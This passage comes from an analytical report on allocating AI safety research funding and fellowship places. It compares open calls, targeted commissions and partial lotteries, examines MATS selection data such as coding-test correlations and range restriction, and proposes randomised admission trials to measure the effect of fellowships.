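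Targeting doesn't avoid this problem. A manager who chooses alone may be just as unreliable as any single reviewer, and nobody will notice because there are no other scores to compare with the manager's.

### What targeting can add

Competition can't support work that nobody proposes. DARPA argues that national security problems with no immediate commercial payoff are "underfunded and under-explored" because companies concentrate on other things. That argument is hard to accept for whole areas of AI safety research, since interpretability and control are two of the largest areas at MATS and Anthropic's fellowship covers both. It is more plausible for some individual questions, such as how to keep an agent from mixing data with different levels of secrecy, which few fellows have any reason to study.

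Even when the gap is real, the planner has to find people to fill it. The obvious candidates already work on other subjects, and Fang and Casadevall think most scientists are now too specialised to move to fields with more money. Suppose a researcher produces work worth 10 points a year on her usual subject and would produce 15 a year on the planner's, after six months of learning in which she produces nothing. If she switches on a one-year grant, she produces 7.5 points instead of 10. Over three years she produces 37.5 instead of 30, and she breaks even at 18 months.

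If learning takes that long, AI Forge's 12-month awards are too short for researchers to justify changing subject unless they expect another grant afterwards. The awards would then be more likely to go to teams that already work on something close to a challenge. Funding these teams can still be useful, especially if they were short of compute, but it adds fewer people to the area than one would expect from the number of grants.

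The Alignment Project tries to make it easier for researchers to move into AI safety by asking questions that suit their discipline's existing tools, so that economists such as Bergemann and Morris can keep doing economics. A planner could also pay for new researchers, who have less to give up than established ones, but the work would have to wait while they train.

Targeting also depends on the planner's agenda being right. Fang and Casadevall warn that setting priorities can magnify bias and make funders miss discoveries, and they cite an estimate that a third of anticancer drugs came from chance findings rather than targeted searches for cancer drugs. Without knowing how much money went into each kind of research, we can't tell from this estimate which was more productive. Targeted research also produces some chance findings.

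DARPA plans to revise its challenges every six months, which is sensible when priorities change so quickly. But each project lasts 12 months, so the challenges may have been revised twice by the time a team finishes. Planners can reduce the risk that the work will be out of date by asking for methods that should work on several kinds of model, or by paying in stages and letting a team change direction halfway through.

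### Letting a draw decide

If reviewers can reject poor proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder picks among the rest at random. Fang and Casadevall suggest that a funder with enough money for 10% of applications should enter the best 20–30% in the draw. Losing applications could be entered again four months later without being rewritten, and each researcher could have only one application in a draw.

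Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications, lets 250 into a draw and funds 100. Each application in the draw has a 40% chance, and the 150 that miss out carry over to the next round. If 250 new applications qualify for that round, 400 compete for 100 grants and the chance falls to 25%. Carrying applications over saves people from rewriting them, but it can't make up for a shortage of money.

The draw reduces waste because each applicant has less to gain from a stronger proposal. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a lottery that admits 45% of applicants to the draw has the same average value and waste per grant as a competition that funds 45%, however many win. If 7.5% of applicants win, the lottery would have a net gain of 0.28 per grant, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary competition, but its average funded project would be worth 0.66 instead of 0.86. A funder that has a fixed number of grants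 and doesn't care about applicants' time would therefore prefer the competition.

The Alignment Project could have drawn its 60 winners from the 101 shortlisted outlines. Under the same assumptions, the net gain would have risen only to about 0.16, because the shortlist was already very selective. But the 41 unsuccessful teams wouldn't have had to write full proposals, and the sponsors could have spent their time on projects that were going ahead. However, reviewers would have committed the money before seeing detailed plans and budgets.

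Several funders already use partial lotteries, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a German programme that held its lottery before peer review. The share of women rose and the estimated cost fell, but the study was observational, so something else may have caused the changes.

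The most common objection to lotteries is political. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, supports the idea but thinks funders have been slow to adopt it because staff and politicians find it unpalatable. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* adds that researchers want their peers to judge them, and that applicants might develop their ideas less thoroughly if a draw made the final decision. The concern about less developed ideas is more serious, because some of the effort a lottery saves would have improved the research. However, the Alignment Project could still provide sponsors after the draw.

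Lotteries can be hard on groups that depend on one grant. If a lottery funds 40% of applications, a university with 50 applications can expect about 20 grants and plan accordingly. A small non-profit with one application has a 60% chance of getting nothing, however good its last project was. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* raises a similar concern about large research groups, for which a gap in funding may do the most damage. A funder could exempt renewals from the lottery, but that would leave less money for new applicants.

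A draw also gives no extra support to a neglected area. If a tenth of the qualified applications are about security, security projects will get a tenth of the grants on average, and with only ten grants there is about a 35% chance that they get none. The funder can prevent this by holding a separate draw for security. Before any draw for safety research, reviewers would also have to reject projects that could help attackers or speed up dangerous capabilities, because a lottery gives every qualified project the same chance.

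### Combining the methods

Funders can split the pool between both methods. Suppose the Alignment Project ran again with £27 million and set aside 20%, or £5.4 million, to commission work that fills gaps. At the previous average grant size, the open call would support 48 projects instead of 60. The 12 projects that lost out would be the lowest-ranked winners. If reviewers can barely distinguish them from the next 12, losing them would be little worse than losing any other 12 good proposals.

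Holding the open call first would make sense, because the institute could then see which of its questions had attracted good proposals and use the reserve for the others. If it couldn't find a suitable team by a fixed date, it could release the money to the best remaining applicants, as under a soft floor. This takes longer than running the call and commissioning work at the same time, but it avoids spending the reserve on work that applicants would have proposed anyway.

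In Fang and Casadevall's lottery, programme officers could similarly support an important field that had been unlucky in the draw, or a researcher who kept qualifying and losing. Gross and Bergstrom suggest letting officers scout for promising people and projects, which would spare some researchers from writing competitive proposals. They also warn that scouts may keep rewarding people who are already successful and create new barriers for long-underrepresented groups. Publishing each grant with a short explanation would at least let others see any such pattern.

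Open calls work well when many groups could work on a problem and nobody knows which approach is best. Listing priorities helps when outsiders have the right skills but don't know the questions, which seems to be true of much of the theoretical work the Alignment Project wanted. Regranting is better for small, urgent grants, since the time applicants and reviewers spend on a £10,000 award can easily be worth more than the award itself. A programme manager is useful when several projects have to fit together, for example when one team builds a test environment that four others will use.

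Commissioning works best when planners can describe the result they want and judge its quality, as with translating an existing safety test into Yoruba. For such work, asking two or three teams for a price and a sample would be enough competition.

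## What evidence shows that one allocation rule works better than another?

If an open call and a commission each produce ten good papers, a funder can't tell which was the better use of the money without knowing what the researchers would have done without the funding. Training programmes have a similar problem, because they can observe how the people they admit perform but not how the people they rejected would have performed with the same place.

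For each applicant, let Y₁ be the value of their later work with a place and Y₀ its value without one. The place adds

Y₁ − Y₀,

and nobody can observe both for the same person. Selection scores mostly try to predict Y₁, which is easier, so they would favour Tom over Amina in the earlier example, although a place would add more to her work.

### What a coding test predicted

MATS's unsigned May 2026 analysis links applications to mentors' later ratings of the same people. One part covers CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that applicants in three successive cohorts took.

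The analysis measures how well the test predicted admission by its AUC, or "area under the curve". Pick at random one applicant who got in and one who didn't. The AUC is the chance that the one who got in had the higher score, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For the ratings, it uses a correlation, which is negative if high scorers tend to do worse. The results come from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

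| Cohort | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 0.02 | 71 |

MATS was more likely to admit applicants with good coding test scores, but mentors didn't rate them more highly afterwards. Each of the three cohorts is too small to support a firm conclusion alone. When they are combined, the correlation between test scores and mentor ratings is about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05, so the test probably had little or no positive relation to ratings among the people MATS admitted.

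### Why a weak correlation can mislead

Ratings exist only for fellows, who are much more alike than applicants are. This shrinks correlations, an effect that statisticians call *range restriction*. Suppose a test has a correlation of ρ with performance among all applicants, and the spread of scores among those admitted is k times the spread in the whole pool. The correlation among those admitted is then about

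r = ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²).

If a programme admits the top 10% of applicants on the test and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of scores among fellows is about 0.41 times that of all applicants. A correlation of 0.5 between scores and ratings in the whole pool then falls to 0.23 among fellows, and one of 0.3 falls to 0.13. Seventy ratings are too few to reliably distinguish 0.13 from zero.

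The restriction at MATS was probably milder than this, because reviewers considered more than coding. An AUC of 0.70 means that in 30% of pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the rejected applicant had the better coding score. But selecting on several criteria causes another distortion. Suppose performance depends equally on coding and research skill, and a programme admits three people whose marks for the two are 9 and 5, 7 and 7, and 5 and 9. All three perform equally well, so their coding marks don't predict performance even though coding accounts for half of it. People with weak coding scores presumably got into MATS because they impressed reviewers in some other way, which could produce the slightly negative correlations in two of the cohorts.

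A selection score can look much more accurate in one group of applicants than in another, as MATS's own score shows. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score's AUC for being ranked by at least one stream was 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the last stage. The higher figure is partly circular, since streams couldn't rank people whom the score had already kept out. Neither figure measures research ability, because the streams ranked people before the programme began. The analysis also recommends a minimum score because streams almost never ranked the lowest scorers in the last stage. A minimum would save mentors time, but the rankings don't show that those applicants would have done badly.

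The relevant correlation depends on the decision. A mentor choosing between two strong applicants needs to know how well the coding test works among strong applicants, and for that purpose MATS has good reason to give the test less weight, as its analysis recommends. The results don't rule out that a low minimum score would help exclude people who can barely program. The same caution applies to Fang and Casadevall's finding about review scores, which covered only the top 20% of funded applications.

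### How much can an application explain?

A single test might fail where a whole application succeeds. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines several features, including education, technical background and the coding score, to predict ratings. In the last two cohorts it adds reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publication record. The usual measure is explained variance,

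R² = 1 − (variation left over after prediction) / (total variation).

R² was 8%, 34% and 26% in the three cohorts. MATS's summary gives it as "at most ~25%", but two of the three figures are higher. An R² of 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51 between predicted and actual ratings, but it reduces the typical error by only 14% compared with predicting the average for everyone.

The true figure could be lower. With 55 people in the last cohort, six irrelevant features would "explain" about 11% of the variation by chance, and MATS doesn't report testing its predictions on new people. The data are also in some doubt, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 and 58 people for the first two cohorts, while the detailed report lists 57 and 67.

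But range restriction and errors in the ratings may each have made the figures too low. If half of the variation in ratings were noise, even a perfect prediction of real performance would explain only 50% of that variation, and 26% would be about half of the maximum possible.

The ratings seem rather noisy. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation. This may be a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's research also gives high marks for everything else. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans hardly agree with mentors' ratings, with correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts. The plan scores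 also had almost no relation to later publications. A selection rule could therefore look good by one of these measures and useless by another.

MATS also compares average ratings over time. The mean was 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, and the fourth was the first to have some central review of applications. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports no clear improvement and suggests that the quality of applicants limits the results more than the selection method does. The averages can't establish this, because mentors probably judge fellows partly against each other, which would keep the average near 7 even if everyone improved. The fourth cohort did best, with 40% of its fellows rated 8 or higher compared with 25% in the third, but different mentors gave those ratings, so central review may not explain the difference.

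The analysis also includes an attempt to compare two selection methods directly. A simple form of the language-model grading from summer 2026, applied to earlier fellows' applications, explained about 5% of the variation in their ratings, while the central review used in the previous cohort explained about 17%. MATS calls the comparison unfair because it left out most of the new scoring system. It also covers only people admitted under the older methods.

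### What alumni figures leave out

Many programmes judge themselves by what their alumni do. The research programme LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship reports 70%, or 58 of 83 people. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed the public evidence from 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures.

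People who apply to a safety fellowship already want to work in safety, and the programme picks those with the best prospects. Suppose 90 of 100 fellows enter the field, but 80 of them would have done so anyway. The programme has added ten people, and perhaps fewer if some of them took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks such people are especially likely to have entered the field without the programme.

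Low response rates add to the uncertainty. In that survey, 46% of people replied. If 80% of those who replied to such a survey worked in AI safety, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on how many of the non-respondents also did. People with good outcomes are probably more likely to reply.

Surveys can ask alumni what would have happened without the programme, though people find this hard to judge about themselves. Among alumni who responded to MATS, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, a category that covers everything from slight doubt to near certainty. *MATS alumni impact analysis* also reports that 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months. In the newer alumni survey, to which 123 people chose to reply, respondents most often credited MATS with giving them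 connections and a stronger CV. Those benefits are real for the fellow, but research gains very little if the name on the CV gets one person a job ahead of another who is equally able.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the criticism that the programme mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster. That could be valuable even if few of them needed MATS to get there. Bringing 80 people into the field six months early adds 40 years of work, as much as ten extra people would do in four years. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results, so funders may have seen better evidence than the public has.

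### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

A better comparison group is the people who only just missed out. In a *regression discontinuity* study, researchers plot applicants' later results against their selection scores and look for a jump at the cut-off. If a programme funds everyone who scores at least 70, applicants with 69 and 71 should be much the same except that one group got the award. The model is

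outcome = smooth function of score + τ × award + error,

where τ is the size of the jump and so the effect of the award on people near the line.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this method to successful and unsuccessful applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A postdoctoral training award led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. A simpler comparison that adjusted for differences between applicants produced a similar estimate.

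This is good evidence that a funded training place can change what someone produces, but it comes from biomedical awards made decades ago, which differ from a 12-week fellowship. An extra paper may also have little to do with reducing risk. The estimate applies to people near the cut-off, so the award may have done more or less for the top applicants.

Later research on the same NIH programme looked at careers as well as papers. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* found that, among people who applied between 1996 and 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. It raised the chance of winning an R01, the standard grant for an independent researcher, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. Some of this increase could come from experience with NIH's application process rather than better research.

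NIH staff don't always fund applications in order of their peer-review scores, so researchers can compare selection by score with selection by staff. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* finds that scores predicted high-quality science and later independence better than staff discretion did. This is closer to a direct test of an allocation rule than anything available from AI safety. The paper also concludes that regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and below a cut-off, doesn't fit many systems of research funding. The cut-off matters less if staff can fund people below it.

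Other comparisons with rejected applicants have given mixed results. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that grants to young medical researchers in Russia led to no additional publications or citations. When it combined this result with studies from four other countries, it found a small effect, which it attributes to already productive scientists maturing rather than to the money. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* compared 55 fellows in a mentored cancer-research programme with 47 unsuccessful applicants and found that the fellows did considerably better. Mentoring makes this programme more like MATS, but the comparison included all the rejected applicants, so the fellows may have been stronger to begin with.

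Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* also studied R01s. It found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication, the same as a training award that costs a small fraction as much. The R01's effect may be small partly because established researchers who miss one grant often find another. The comparison suggests that early-career awards can be better value than large grants, if publications are a fair measure for both.

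No similar study of compute grants seems to exist, so nobody knows how much research an extra 10,000 GPU-hours produces. A cut-off study would be difficult, because centres often award part of what a team asks for, and rejected teams can buy time elsewhere. Randomly varying the size of awards would be more informative. A cluster's operators could approve 100 suitable projects, give 10,000 GPU-hours each to 50 chosen at random and 20,000 each to the rest, then compare what the two groups produced. This would measure the marginal value of compute directly, provided the projects could use the larger amount.

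### A trial that a fellowship could run

Thomas-Walters proposes a cut-off study of AI safety programmes, using application scores the programmes already have and public information about where applicants work now. The programmes would need past applicants' consent or another sound legal basis for using their scores. The study would cost little and could start at once, but it would need many applicants near the cut-off, probably from several programmes.

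The study would also need a cutoff that largely decides who gets a place, so the waiting list would suit it better than MATS's central score. In summer 2026, passing the central score only let people compete for a place. If passing raised someone's chance of a place by ten percentage points, the jump in later results at the cutoff would be a tenth of the place's real effect. Detecting it would take about 100 times as many people as it would if the cutoff alone decided who got a place.

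Randomly assigning places to applicants near the admission threshold would give a clearer answer. Suppose a programme has 120 places. Mentors name 80 applicants they definitely want, and all of them get in. Mentors also name another 80 they would be happy to supervise, and a draw within each stream gives 40 of them a place. Eighteen months later, someone who doesn't know the result checks the progress of all 80 people in the draw. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so finding 80 such applicants seems realistic.

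The organisers should publish their main outcome and method of analysis before the draw. Otherwise, they could look at jobs, papers and citations and report whichever came out best. Full-time work on AI safety after 18 months, the measure Thomas-Walters suggests, is easy to observe, though they would have to decide in advance which jobs count. They should also compare everyone who won the draw with everyone who lost, including winners who turned down their place, because leaving them out would make the groups different again.

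For a yes-or-no outcome, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ is the share who succeed with a place and p₀ the share who succeed without one. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If half of the losing group would be working in AI safety anyway, the trial needs the following numbers.

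| Share working in AI safety after winning the draw | People per group | Total | Rounds with 80 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91 | 182 | 3 |
| 65% | 167 | 334 | 5 |
| 60% | 385 | 770 | 10 |

A 15-point effect seems plausible, so a reasonable target would be around 330 people, or somewhat more to allow for those who can't be traced. One large fellowship would take five rounds to reach that number, but several programmes together could reach it within a year or two. A study could need fewer people if an independent panel rated each person's best research. If a place improved those ratings by half a standard deviation, 63 people per group would be enough.

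People who lose the draw may get into another fellowship, which makes the effect harder to detect. If 30% of them find an equivalent place and 10% of the winners decline theirs, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the fellowship's effect, and the trial needs nearly three times as many people. The smaller difference would still be useful to a funder deciding whether to add places to a field that already has many programmes.

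Kidd objects that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and that slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. The design limits this risk by leaving the mentors' definite choices out of the draw. A draw among people near the cutoff may also do less harm than he fears if first impressions are unreliable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's reassessment of 60 junior safety researchers. The changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten, and the two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

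The trial would provide less evidence about the very best fellows. If two people produce half the value of a cohort of 120, and mentors had definitely wanted both, the trial would not measure the effect of giving them places. It would still show whether the programme should grow or shrink by 40 places.

A similar trial could compare selection rules. Suppose two rules would each choose 100 people and agree on 80. The trial would need only the 40 people they disagree on, 20 chosen by each rule. The programme could give places at random to half of each 20 and see which group gained more from them. Detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many people as detecting one gain of the same size, so this would need many rounds. MATS could more easily test one part of a rule, for example by hiding the coding score from reviewers for a random half of applicants. If mentors later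 rated the two sets of fellows equally, the coding score would have added little to the selection.

### Why areas are harder to compare than people

All of these trials compare people who want similar places. Interpretability applicants can have the same mentors and panel, so a difference between those who get places and those who don't is fairly easy to interpret. If a programme moved 20 places from interpretability to governance, it would have to compare a method for examining neurons with advice that might influence a law. It could count how many people in each area found jobs, but that would assume that jobs in the two areas are equally valuable, which is what the allocator is trying to find out.

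There are also too few areas to randomise. Giving extra places to three of MATS's seven tracks at random would leave only three areas to compare with four, however many fellows were in each. The two groups would affect each other, and some benefits may take ten years to appear, by which time the areas could be quite different.

Trials can still improve a few of the estimates used to divide resources between areas. A programme that ran the same lottery for places in governance and in interpretability would learn how much a place in each raises the chance of a career in that area. An allocator could use these results instead of guessing, but would still need to judge how much the work in each area is worth.
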